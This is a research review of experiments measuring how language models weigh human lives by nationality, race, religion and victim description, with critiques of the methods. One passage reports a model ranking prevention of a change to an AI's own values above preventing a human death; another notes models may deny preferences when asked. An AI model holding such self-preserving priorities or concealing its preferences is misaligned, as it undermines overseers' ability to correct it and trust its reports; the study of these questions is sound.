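Existing tests of bias in models do not settle whether news coverage in training text shapes their beliefs about deaths. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some of them. Their availability test adds a recent example to a question and measures how much the model's probability estimate changes. The example is in the prompt, whereas news coverage would have to act through the training text, and the questions are about business decisions rather than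 deaths.

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) include a group of biases about salience, meaning how much something stands out, but they score it by whether a model's choice between two options depends on which comes first. The order changed the choice in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama 3.3 and 66% for Qwen2.5. This is a real fault, but it wouldn't make a model overestimate how common murders are. In later experiments, they warned models that vivid events can seem more frequent than they are, but they attached the warning to the same kind of comparison and not to questions about how often events happen.

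A direct test would be to ask current models how many people die from each cause and compare the answers with official figures. Published results of this kind seem to be rare, and they would be hard to interpret, because a model with uncertain estimates might pull them all towards a middle value, whatever the news had covered. Suppose each estimate were the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of the true figure and 100,000. For heart disease, which killed 680,981 Americans in 2023, the estimate would be about 261,000. For homicide, which killed about 22,400, it would be about 47,000. The model would underestimate deaths from heart disease, which gets little coverage per death, and overestimate deaths from homicide, which gets a lot. An observer could easily attribute this pattern to news coverage, even though uncertainty alone could produce it.

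Comparing causes with similar death tolls avoids this problem. Suicide, COVID-19 and liver disease each caused between 2.1% and 2.3% of the deaths in Our World in Data's comparison for 2023, but suicide and COVID-19 each got more than ten times as much New York Times coverage as liver disease. If a model estimated much higher death tolls for those two than for liver disease, news attention would be a more likely explanation than general uncertainty. The test would be more informative for countries whose mortality statistics rarely appear in print, because a model may have memorised the American statistics.

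## How models trade lives against each other

In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety asked OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o to choose between saving stated numbers of people from 11 countries. They calculated exchange rates from its choices and reported that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

### From choices to utilities

Each question presents two outcomes, labelled A and B. A might be that 10 people from Pakistan survive a terminal illness, and B that 20 people from the United States do. The model has to reply with the letter of the "implied state of the world" it would prefer. Mazeika and colleagues put most questions to the model ten times and also swapped the two options, because models sometimes favour one letter.

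They then estimated a utility for each outcome, which is a number for how strongly the model prefers it. Models don't always give the same answer, so the method treats each utility as varying randomly around an average, μ, with a spread of σ. The chance that the model chooses outcome x over outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

Φ turns the difference into a probability using the normal distribution, or bell curve. A difference of zero gives 50%, and larger differences give probabilities closer to 100%. A computer searches for the values of μ and σ that best fit all the choices.

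The last step is to fit a curve for each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

N is the number of people saved. The constant b is the utility of saving one person, because ln(1) is zero, and the slope a is how quickly utility rises with N. Mazeika and colleagues left out any group whose utilities did not fit such a curve well.

### From utilities to an exchange rate

In an invented example, the curve is 0.5 × ln(N) + 1 for country P and 0.5 × ln(N) for country Q. Saving N(P) people from P and N(Q) people from Q have the same utility when

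0.5 × ln(N(Q)) = 0.5 × ln(N(P)) + 1

Rearranging gives ln(N(Q) ÷ N(P)) = 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, so the ratio is exp(2), or 7.4. The model's choices treat 74 people from Q as equal to 10 from P. When both countries have the same slope, the general formula is

exchange rate = exp(difference in b ÷ a)

This has the same form as the equal-coverage casualty ratio for disasters, so a small gap divided by a shallow slope again gives a very large number. The next table shows four invented models, with every σ set to 1.

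| Chooses P over Q, equal numbers | Chooses saving 100 over saving 10, same country | Gap | Slope | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 79% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| 76% | 56% | 1.0 | 0.1 | 22,000 |
| 56% | 79% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 56% | 51% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 22,000 |

The model in the last row chooses almost at random on every question, yet its exchange rate is as extreme as that of the second model, which clearly favours country P. Interpreting a published exchange rate therefore requires knowing the slope too.

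If the slopes differ, the exchange rate changes with the number of people. Suppose Q's slope is 0.6 and the other numbers stay as in the first example. One person from P then equals 5.3 people from Q, but 1,000 people from P equal only about 1,670 from Q, or 1.7 each. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates how models trade their own payoff against environmental benefits and equality. It reports median exchange rates because the rates are "unbounded and skewed".

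### The results for GPT-4o

GPT-4o's choices put Nigerian lives highest, followed by Pakistani, Indian, Brazilian, Chinese, Japanese, Italian, French, German, British and American lives. They implied that one Nigerian life was worth about 20 American lives. In a similar experiment on religion, one atheist life counted as much as about ten Christian lives. Mazeika and colleagues call these results morally concerning, and add that the model may deny having such preferences when asked directly.

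GPT-4o ranks the value of lives in different countries in nearly the reverse of the order that Western news coverage would predict. The five highest-ranked countries are all poorer than the six lowest-ranked.

An exchange rate of ten is also a much stronger claim than a preference for Japan. It implies that GPT-4o would usually save one Japanese person rather than nine Americans. Another model could use nationality only to break ties, choosing one Japanese person over one American but two Americans over one Japanese person. Both models would rank Japan above the United States, but the second model's exchange rate would be close to one. The method can distinguish them in principle, because it varies the number of people.

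### Allowing the model to be indifferent

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that the ranking came from forcing GPT-4o to choose. They used the same 11 countries, compared every pair in both orders and repeated the comparisons three times. In one version, the model answered on a four-point scale where every answer favoured one country. The other version added "No preference" as a fifth point in the middle.

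GPT-4o chose "No preference" in every comparison that offered it, so all 11 countries got the same score. On the four-point scale, it again favoured some countries over others. Khan and colleagues conclude that the unequal values result largely from how the experimenter asks the question.

That conclusion is plausible but goes a little beyond what the experiment tested. Khan and colleagues averaged the ratings and did not estimate exchange rates, so they did not test whether GPT-4o would sacrifice nine Americans for one Japanese person. A model that values lives unequally might well answer "no preference" too, because that is the safest answer a chatbot can give. Their result is consistent with a model that treats lives equally and breaks ties by nationality, or with one that has learned to say it treats lives equally.

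How a model breaks ties could still matter in practice. A hospital with one dose and two patients can't act on the answer "no preference". A model that advised thousands of hospitals would favour the same nationalities every time unless someone told it to choose at random.

### Changing the wording, order and language

The original question is ambiguous in a more basic way, because the model must choose which state of the world it would prefer without being told what happens to the people in the other option. A model could take this as a question about which piece of news would be better to hear. News that a patient in Nigeria survived a terminal illness might suggest that good treatment is reaching Nigeria, while the same news from the United States would suggest very little. The model could then prefer the Nigerian news without valuing the Nigerian patient's life more.

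An independent commentator reran the released code on GPT-4o with the original wording and a new one. In the new wording, each option stated that one group survives and the other dies, which turned the question into an ordinary rescue dilemma.

| Exchange rate for GPT-4o | Original wording | Both groups' fates stated |
|---|---|---|
| American lives equal to one Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives equal to one Nigerian life | 1.9 | 1.2 |
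| Christian lives equal to one atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The order of the countries stayed the same, but most of the inequality disappeared. Even with the original wording, the rerun produced a ratio of 6.2 American lives to one Japanese life, compared with the published figure of roughly ten. The remaining ratio of 1.7 may reflect a real preference, noise, or some other feature of the question.

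Mazeika replied that the question was meant to compare whole states of the world, and that making the options mutually exclusive changes which states are being compared. This reply defends the method but makes it harder to describe the result as the value of an American life. He also said that adding "who would otherwise die", to rule out differences in health care, had little effect on the size of the exchange rates.

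A medical triage question would be a stricter test than either wording. It could give each patient's age, diagnosis and chance of survival, then change only the nationality. It would then be hard to attribute any difference in the model's choices to medical need.

When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two options, it tended to answer A whichever option was labelled A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how the models express indifference when they have to choose. Averaging over both orders of the options turns "always A" into 50% for each option, and they found that utilities fitted the choices much better after this correction.

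The correction works well when the model always picks the same letter, but small deviations can still affect the exchange rate. Suppose a model always answers A when country P is option A, and answers A 90% of the time when country Q is option A. Averaged over both orders, it chooses P 55% of the time, which is a utility gap of 0.18 if every σ is 1. That gap gives an exchange rate of 1.4 if the slope is 0.5, and 5.9 if the slope is 0.1.

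Mazeika and colleagues also translated their questions into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish, and found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated strongly across languages. These questions covered general outcomes, not lives by nationality. The correlation will be high if a model prefers curing a disease to an asteroid impact in every language, even if its ranking of countries changes completely. That ranking might well depend on language, since GPT-3.5 gave different death tolls for the same airstrikes when asked in Hebrew and in Arabic.

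*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) reports that models recommend different compensation for a one-hour delay in different countries, and that some models' answers depend much more on the wording than others'. Wages and living costs could justify some of the variation between countries, but they are a much weaker reason to save one person over another.

### Letting the model reason first

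A model that must answer with a single letter can't reason first. Mazeika has said that letting models reason before they answer brings the exchange rates much closer to 1. He compared the two sets of results to a person's quick intuitions and considered judgments.

This affects how much weight to give the headline figures, because a system that makes decisions about lives would probably reason first. A model that has just written that nationality is irrelevant is likely to pick the larger number of people. But companies may skip the reasoning to save time or money, and then the quick answers are the relevant ones.

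Even when a model reasons first, its answers also depend on the surrounding task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) let five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Small 4, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Llama 3) reason for up to 768 tokens before each choice. They sometimes asked the question by itself and sometimes as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

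The 50 outcomes included preventing one death, or adding one year of life, in each of seven world regions. Across all 50 outcomes, the rankings in different contexts were nearly the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. For the 14 outcomes about human life, the average correlation was 0.88, and the correlation between the two contexts that differed most averaged 0.71 across the models.

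Those last two figures are weaker evidence of consistency than they appear. If a model always ranks preventing a death above adding a year of life, its rankings in two contexts will have a correlation of about 0.75 on average, even if the order of the regions is random. A correlation of 0.71 could therefore occur without any stable order of regions. Consistency also varied by model. Qwen3's lowest correlation was 0.42, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 0.96, so Claude did rank these outcomes consistently.

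Trhlik and colleagues also report that, for the median pair of outcomes, the exchange rate changed by a factor of 2.47 between the most different contexts. They calculated each rate by dividing one outcome's utility by the other's, so the rates aren't numbers of lives, and most of the pairs involve things like money, animals or computer chips. If preventing a death has a utility of 2.0 in one region and 1.6 in another, the exchange rate by their method is 1.25. On a logarithmic curve with a slope of 0.5, the same gap would mean that preventing 2.2 deaths in the second region is worth as much as preventing one in the first. The factor of 2.47 is good evidence that utilities depend on context, but it can't be used to correct the figure of ten American lives.

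Some of the changes affected how lives ranked against other things. When the task was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing one death below preventing a change to an AI system's own values for six of the seven regions. It did the same for two regions when the task was a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

### Retests on newer models

Arctotherium (2025), a pseudonymous blogger, used a similar method to compare lives by race, nationality, religion and sex in a range of models. GPT-5 valued a white life at about a twentieth of a life from any other racial group, and valued the other groups almost equally. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued a white life at an eighth of a black life and an eighteenth of a South Asian life. Grok 4 Fast was the only model that valued all the racial groups about equally.

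These ratios have the same weaknesses as the original ones because the method is so similar, but one comparison is still informative. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" highest among several groups of immigrants, citizens and officials, and "illegal aliens" second lowest. The two terms describe the same people, so the difference must come from the words. A name that appears mostly in sympathetic text may get a higher utility than one that appears mostly in hostile text.

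Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the forced-choice experiment on seven models without letting them reason before answering. They list the three outcomes each model ranked highest and the three it ranked lowest. For countries, all the highest-ranked outcomes involved saving 60 people, and all the lowest-ranked involved saving one.

| Model | Saving 60 people ranked highest | Saving one person ranked lowest |
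|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | Indonesia, Bangladesh, Vietnam | Saudi Arabia, Russia, Turkmenistan |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Kenya, Ethiopia, DR Congo | Russia, Saudi Arabia, Turkmenistan |
| Kimi K2.5 | Eswatini, DR Congo, Tanzania | North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Russia |
| GLM-5.1 | Nigeria, Sudan, Ethiopia | Norway, Saudi Arabia, Germany |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | DR Congo, Sudan, Yemen | Russia, Germany, United States |
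| Qwen3.5 9B | Bangladesh, Yemen, Sudan | Saudi Arabia, Russia, Maldives |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | DR Congo, Ethiopia, Yemen | Finland, Norway, United Kingdom |

The direction is broadly the same as for GPT-4o, with African and poorer Asian countries ranked highest. In almost every case, the models also correctly gave a higher utility to saving more people from the same country.

Zhou and Ackerman did not calculate exchange rates, and they can't be calculated from the extremes of the rankings alone. For DeepSeek V3.2, saving 60 Kenyans had a utility of 1.73 and saving one Russian had a utility of −1.66, a difference of 3.39. If 3.09 of this comes from the number of people and 0.30 from nationality, the exchange rate is about 1.5 Russians per Kenyan. If 2.00 comes from the number of people and 1.39 from nationality, it is about 17.

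The results on religion are enough to estimate DeepSeek V3.2's exchange rate between Christians and atheists. The model gave saving 1,000 Christians a utility of 2.49 and saving one Christian −2.57, so a logarithmic curve through these points has a slope of 5.06 ÷ ln(1,000) = 0.73. Saving one atheist had a utility of −2.61, only 0.04 lower than saving one Christian, so the exchange rate is about exp(0.04 ÷ 0.73), or 1.06 atheists to one Christian. For groups of 1,000, it could be as high as about 1.5. The published figure for GPT-4o was ten Christians to one atheist, so models can differ in both the size and the direction of such preferences, even when the questions are nearly the same.

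Zhou and Ackerman left out the most advanced models of the time because of the cost. None of these tests of how models trade lives against each other includes Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, which Chen and colleagues used in their experiment with satellite images.

### Why poorer countries rank higher

Stating what happens to both groups reduced GPT-4o's exchange rate from 6.2 to 1.7, so forced choice and ambiguous wording probably account for much of the size of its rates. They don't explain the order of the countries. If a model had no preference and chose at random, Nigeria would be as likely to come last as first, and the newer models would not keep ranking similar countries at the top.

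**Post-training against bias.** Developers train models not to disparage disadvantaged groups, and the training may overshoot, so that a model favours those groups whenever it has to choose. This fits the results on race and the low rank of the United States and western Europe. It fits less well with the low ranks of Russia, Saudi Arabia, Turkmenistan and North Korea, which together take up 13 of the 21 places in the last column of the table. Five of the seven models come from Chinese companies other than DeepSeek, which is also Chinese, so the training would need to have similar effects in two countries with different politics. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version would test this explanation directly.

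Text about poverty and injustice may teach models to value some lives more than others. A model may have read thousands of appeals to save lives in Sudan or Yemen and hardly any to save lives in Norway. It would then learn that writers treat a life saved in Sudan as especially good news. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar utilities, and suggest this is because their pretraining data overlaps. That would explain why models from different companies agree, though they may also agree because developers train some models on the output of others.

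Under this explanation, news coverage influences the ranking through what writers say about a place rather than how often they mention it. The amount of coverage alone would be a poor predictor. Eswatini, Turkmenistan and the Maldives all rarely make international news, yet Eswatini is at the top of one model's ranking, while Turkmenistan and the Maldives are at the bottom of other models' rankings.

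A model may favor people in poor countries because it assumes they have greater need, with less access to treatment or families that depend more on them. That would be a belief about their circumstances, not a higher weight on their lives. It would explain why Norway and Germany rank low but not why North Korea does. Mazeika's check with the words "who would otherwise die" is evidence against the simplest version, in which the model assumes the American patient would have survived anyway. The check does not rule out other kinds of need, such as a family's loss of income.

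The low rank of Russia, Saudi Arabia and North Korea suggests that models may transfer criticism of a state to its citizens. These experiments were not designed to test this, but an experimenter could do so by comparing "a person from Russia" with "a nurse in a village in Siberia", or by saying that the patient opposes the government.

A model's ranking of countries also depends on the subject of the question. Kerche and colleagues, cited by Trhlik and colleagues, found in an audit that GPT-4o mini systematically favours richer, Western places in a wide range of comparisons, including subjective ones. GPT-4o gave almost the same answers in that audit, but it put those countries last when the question was about saving lives. Its answers therefore don't all come from one general preference for some countries. This fits the explanations based on need or injustice better than it fits a simple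 preference for Nigerians.

These explanations could all be partly right, and the existing experiments don't show how much each contributes. To separate them, an experimenter would need to state the patients' circumstances, test base models, and vary the words used for the same group.

### Whether the preferences affect what models do

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models work harder for the outcomes they rank highly. They asked each of the seven models to write essays, grant proposals, translations and reports on technical incidents for an imaginary competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low, such as saving a certain number of people from a particular country. Three other models then judged the entries without knowing which outcome the sponsor would pay for.

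The entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Telling the models to make a great effort raised their success rate to 76.8%, so they could do better and the judges could detect it. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not improve the writing compared with no prize.

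Zhou and Ackerman conclude that such preferences are not necessarily a safety concern, because they don't motivate the models as desires motivate people. This eases the concern that a model might pursue its preferences on its own initiative, but is less reassuring when a model ranks patients or distributes aid, because biased decisions can harm people even if the preferences behind them don't motivate the model.

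Some evidence suggests that a model's utilities also predict its answers to open questions, not just its single-letter answers. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum, and the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This result may not extend to choices between people, because people have an equal claim to rescue and a model has more reason to hide a preference between them than between paintings.

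## How models allocate aid and whether they act on the principles they state

*Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) reports that language models give slightly more to help one hungry child described in the prompt than to help millions of people described only with statistics. This identified victim effect could cause skewed news coverage to influence aid decisions, because journalists describe some victims more personally than others. Raiyan also tested whether models with information about the bias avoid it.

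### The five-dollar experiment

Raiyan collected 51,955 usable answers from 16 models in ten experiments. In the first experiment, he told each model that it had earned $5 for completing a survey and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children, to relieve a food crisis in Africa. One version of the prompt described a child such as Rokia, a poor seven-year-old girl from Mali who might starve. The other gave statistics, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. Both texts come from a 2007 experiment on people by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic. The model chose a whole number of dollars from 0 to 5.

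The models gave an average of $4.06 to a described child and $3.79 after reading the statistics. Raiyan reports such differences as Cohen's d, which divides the difference by the typical spread of individual answers, here about $1.22:

d = (4.06 − 3.79) ÷ 1.22 = 0.22

This is a small effect, but it averages over models that behaved very differently. The table shows half of them.

| Model | Described child | Statistics | Difference | Cohen's d |
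|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | +$1.18 | 1.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | +$1.60 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | +$0.99 | 1.38 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | $3.11 | $2.25 | +$0.86 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −$0.05 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −$0.30 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −$0.68 | −0.85 |

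Cohen's d can mislead when a model hardly varies its answers. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the described child only 5 cents less, yet its d was −0.30. The base Llama model gave 86 cents more, and its d was 0.47.

This also affects the comparison between the two versions of Llama 3 70B, from which Raiyan concludes that instruction tuning amplifies the bias. Cohen's d roughly triples, from 0.47 to 1.38, but the difference in dollars rises only from $0.86 to $0.99. Most of the increase in d comes from more uniform answers. Dividing each difference by its d shows that the typical spread of answers fell from about $1.83 to $0.72. At the base model's spread, the instruction-tuned model's d would have been only 0.54. However, the instruction-tuned model gave every described child the full $5, so a higher limit might have revealed a larger difference.

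No other pair of models can settle the matter. The smaller base model, Llama 3 8B, often failed to answer in the required format. Its instruction-tuned version and Gemini 2.5 Flash both gave $5 every time, so their answers can't show whether they would favour one kind of victim if they had more to give. When Raiyan left out these two models, the pooled effect rose slightly, to 0.27.

### How stable the answers are

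The results are less certain than the number of answers suggests. Raiyan used up to five wordings of each text and repeated each question up to ten times at a setting that lets answers vary. Yet every average he lists for a single model in the first experiment is a multiple of 20 or 25 cents. Fifty whole-dollar answers could average any multiple of 2 cents, so each model almost certainly gave the same answer every time it was given the same wording. A hundred answers from one model would then provide about as much information as ten. The largest effect, Kimi K2.5's, comes from only 35 answers.

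Some results also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. GPT-5.2 gave the described child 40 cents more at a temperature of zero, but a dollar less at 0.7. GPT-OSS-120B changed in the opposite direction, from 40 cents less to $2.20 more. Raiyan classifies GPT-5.2 as "rationally inverted", but a reasoned preference for helping larger groups should not depend on temperature.

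It is also unclear whether models show more of this bias than people do. Raiyan compares the effect of 0.22 he found in models with an effect of about 0.10 for single victims in a 2016 review of human studies. He describes the models' effect as twice the human one in one passage and as comparable to it in another. In 2023, Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the 2007 experiment with a larger group of people and found no reliable effect. *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (2026) reports that charts designed to make readers see the people behind the data have at best a small effect on helping.

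A model gives up nothing by donating, so the money is more hypothetical than in a study of people. Its answer may show what a generous reply usually looks like in writing but very little about how the model would divide a real budget.

### Instructions to reason

In another experiment, Raiyan added instructions about how to think before answering.

| Instruction | Described child | Statistics | Cohen's d |
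|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Think step by step | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Think about the victims' feelings | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Think about lives saved per dollar | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

The step-by-step instruction nearly tripled the effect. The cost-effectiveness instruction removed it, mainly by raising gifts to the statistical victims by 40 cents. Raiyan suggests that a model reasoning step by step writes a series of sympathetic sentences, each strengthening the next. He says he did not check this against the models' written reasoning.

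The required format casts doubt on this explanation because it puts the donation on the first line and the reasoning on the last. A model that followed it exactly would name the amount before writing any visible reasoning. The instructions may instead have hinted at what the experimenter wanted the model to care about. The step-by-step instruction also asked the model to consider how many people it could help and the best use of charitable dollars, which makes the difference between its results and those of the cost-effectiveness instruction more surprising.

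Mazeika reported that reasoning brought exchange rates between lives closer to 1, which seems to conflict with Raiyan's result, but the tasks differ. A model comparing ten Americans with one Japanese person can reason that nationality is irrelevant, while a model that reads only about Rokia has no other victims to compare her with.

Raiyan recommends that organisations using models to allocate aid tell the models to consider cost-effectiveness. This is sensible, but an average effect near zero does not mean that each model is unbiased, because opposite biases can cancel out. With the step-by-step instruction, the effect ranged from −1.10 in GPT-OSS-20B to 6.37 in the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B. The Llama figure is so high because the model gave nearly every described child $5, which left almost no spread to divide the effect by.

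### Vividness and nearness

News often makes nearby victims both vivid and familiar, so the two influences are hard to separate. Raiyan's last experiment varied both. It either described a seven-year-old who needed medical treatment (Emily from Appalachia in the United States, Katya from Moldova or Rokia from Mali) or gave statistics about children in the same places.

| Place | Described child | Statistics | Added by description |
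|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $4.08 | $2.88 | $1.20 |
| Mali | $3.80 | $2.80 | $1.00 |
| Added by nearness | $0.28 | $0.08 | |

Detailed description raised gifts much more than nearness did. If a newspaper describes an American child in detail but gives only statistics for Mali, the average gift is $1.28 larger for the American child. Description accounts for $1.00 to $1.20 of that difference and nearness for the other 8 to 28 cents, depending on which of the two is changed first. A model with little preference for place could therefore still favour nearby victims, mainly because reporters told their stories.

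One model, GPT-OSS-20B, produced much of the 28-cent gap by giving $4.53 to the near child and $2.76 to the far one. If all 16 models supplied equal numbers of answers, it accounts for about 11 of the 28 cents, and the other 15 models have an average gap of about 18 cents. Some of those 15 gave $5 to every described child, so they could not show a gap.

Emily got more even though Rokia needs the aid more. Rokia weighs 28 pounds and Emily 35, and Rokia has severe malnutrition as well as an illness. Five dollars also buys more medical care in Mali than in the United States, so a model allocating aid to do the most good should have given Rokia more. The result also conflicts with the forced choices between nationalities, in which models tended to rank African lives above American ones.

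The comparison between the two statistical texts is less informative. The American text mentions 50,000 children with serious, treatable illnesses, and the text for Mali and its neighbours mentions 500,000, so the 8-cent difference could come from the numbers, the distance or both. The prompt also invited models to pay for "the medical treatment described below", but the statistical texts describe no particular treatment, which may explain why adding a description raised the amount by a dollar or more here and by only 27 cents in the first experiment.

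Adding a name is not enough to make a victim vivid. In another experiment, Raiyan started with "a child" and added details one at a time. Adding the child's age raised the average gift by 38 cents. Adding her sex, name and home town then lowered it to $3.27, and a full story about her life raised it to $3.62. If the same holds for news, a report that lists the names and ages of the dead would influence a model less than a profile of one of them. White and colleagues found that Chicago's newspapers distributed such personal detail far more unequally than they distributed articles.

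### Smaller gifts to larger groups

Raiyan also varied the number of starving children in Mali from one to three million. The average gift fell from $3.29 to $2.38, which he interprets as psychic numbing. He argues that a rational giver's donation would rise with the number of victims, ideally in proportion.

A giver who values every life equally need not give more to larger groups. If $5 feeds one child for a week, it does so whether one child is starving or three million are, so the giver has no reason to change the amount. The size of the group would matter if the gift paid for something that helped everyone in it, such as a vaccine or a new law. Proportional giving was also impossible in this experiment because the models could give only whole dollars. If three million children got the full $5, one child would have to get less than a thousandth of a cent.

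A giver might even have a reason to give less to the larger group. The first experiment's description of Rokia includes a promise that the donor's gift will change her life for the better, while the statistics include no such promise. A model could therefore allocate more to Rokia because it predicts that the money is more likely to work, without giving her life more weight.

The experiment changed more than the number of victims. The single child had a name, Amara, and an age, while the example Raiyan prints for 100,000 children has neither. Some of the fall in gifts may therefore come from the lack of an identified victim. The number of victims also explained only 6% of the variation in gifts.

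In a comparison without this problem, Raiyan described either one sick child or eight, giving each child a name, an age and a few personal details. The average gift was $3.60 for one child and $3.59 for eight. He calls this "perfect quantity neglect", but a donor would also give the same amount in both cases if they thought it would treat the same number of children.

Measuring how much a model values one life relative to others would require a prompt that states what each donation achieves. For example, a model could choose between feeding one child whose story it has read and feeding two children it knows nothing about. Raiyan came closest to this in an experiment that let models divide $5 between Rokia and a general fund for millions of people. On average, they gave $2.47 to Rokia and $1.28 to the fund, and kept the rest. The models clearly preferred the described child when offered both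 options, but the result doesn't establish how many other lives they would give up for hers, because the prompt didn't say how many people each dollar would help.

### Models that know about the bias

After models chose a donation, Raiyan asked whether they had heard of the identified victim effect and whether it had influenced them. The models identified and explained the effect correctly 94.5% of the time, yet they gave 36 cents more to described victims than to statistical ones. When Raiyan told them about the effect before they chose, the gap grew to 54 cents, because gifts to statistical victims fell by 18 cents while gifts to described victims stayed the same.

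He calls this a bias blind spot and thinks it closely matches the human result. But in the 2007 study, people who learned about the effect gave less to the described victim, and GPT-OSS-20B was the only model that clearly did the same.

The experiment is weaker evidence that models fail to act on their principles than it first appears. In every experiment except the first, Raiyan told all the models that they were participants in a behavioural economics study and should answer "as a person would". A model that knows about the identified victim effect and follows this instruction should show the effect. In the lesson about the effect, Raiyan told the models only that people typically react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics, not that this is a mistake, so the lesson may have made their imitation more accurate.

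Rokia's story is also well known in psychology, so models' training data probably includes descriptions of the original experiment and its result. A model that recognised the text could reproduce the published finding without having learned any such tendency from news or fundraising appeals.

A third experiment gives better evidence of a gap between principle and behaviour. In one version, Raiyan told the models that favouring identified victims is irrational and that they should be consistent and give where the money "can do the most good". Most of the bias remained, with an effect of 0.27, compared with 0.30 and 0.35 in two versions that only described how people react. However, the models were still told to answer as a person would, and the principle came from the experimenter. To test whether models act on their own principles, an experimenter would first have to ask them whether a described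 child deserves more help than an unknown one.

### Word associations and dialect

Other researchers have looked for biases that models deny or avoid when the question is direct. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted a test that psychologists use to study automatic associations in people. They gave a model a list of words and asked it to write one of two group labels next to each. In the 2024 preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, they calculate the bias as

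bias = share of one label's words that fit its stereotype + share of the other label's words that fit its stereotype − 1

A score of 0 means no stereotyping and 1 means complete stereotyping. In one example, GPT-4 wrote "black" next to all eight negative words, such as "agony", and "white" next to all eight positive words, which gives a score of 8/8 + 8/8 − 1 = 1. On a standard test of explicit bias, the same model correctly answered 98% of the ambiguous questions by saying that there was not enough information.

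This example exaggerates the racial bias, because "black" and "white" have emotional meanings as colours. The bias was smaller when Bai and colleagues used African and Arab names. They found stereotyped associations in 19 of 21 tests across eight models, and similar biases in decisions. For instance, GPT-4 was more likely to suggest a Black candidate for a secretary's job and a white candidate for an executive's.

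These models are now old, but *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* repeated the word test in medical settings with somewhat newer ones, including GPT-4o, and found an average score of 0.38. Such scores probably arise partly because the model has to answer with word pairs alone. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its own associations when asked to reconsider. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that letting models reason reduced some of these biases.

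Earlier models showed a similar gap when tested with dialect. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave models a sentence in African American English or standard American English and asked what its speaker was like. The models described Black people fairly positively when a question named their race, but associated speakers of African American English with negative traits and less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, they were also more likely to sentence those speakers to death.

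The death sentences come closest to a judgment about the value of lives, but a model might choose them because it wrongly associates the dialect with crime, without valuing the speaker's life less. The word tests don't compare lives. Both studies show that a model's answer to a direct question about equality doesn't reliably predict how it will treat people when the question is less direct. Neither gives a reason to expect models to share the news's skew towards sudden deaths and nearby places.

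### Patients who contributed to their illness

Models come much closer to treating lives equally when they choose between two patients. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without reasoning. Two patients needed the same kidney, and one had harmed their own health by drinking, smoking or taking drugs. The models could give the kidney to either patient or decide at random.

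| | People | Models with reasoning | Models without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the patient without the harmful habit | 67.6% | 9.4% | 24.7% |

Most models chose at random nearly every time. In a related experiment, they rated patients' responsibility for their behaviour at 4.43 out of 5 on average, almost the same as people's 4.42. But they rated basing the decision on that behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9.

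Hosseini and colleagues call the difference between judging responsibility and acting on it a judgment-consequence gap. They distinguish it from a gap between values and actions, because the models said that ignoring responsibility was fair and then ignored it. The models' written reasoning mostly supports this distinction, since those that chose at random usually acknowledged the patient's responsibility before setting it aside. Most models therefore acted on the principle they stated, and they did so while simulating participants in a study of people. This suggests that role-play alone does not make a model copy human choices.

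In one large exception, Llama 4 Scout almost always chose the patient without the harmful habit. In another, Claude Haiku without reasoning gave a hip replacement to the non-smoker in 85% of cases, though it had always chosen at random for kidneys and lung cancer treatment. Smoking complicates recovery from hip surgery, so this may reflect a judgment about who would benefit more.

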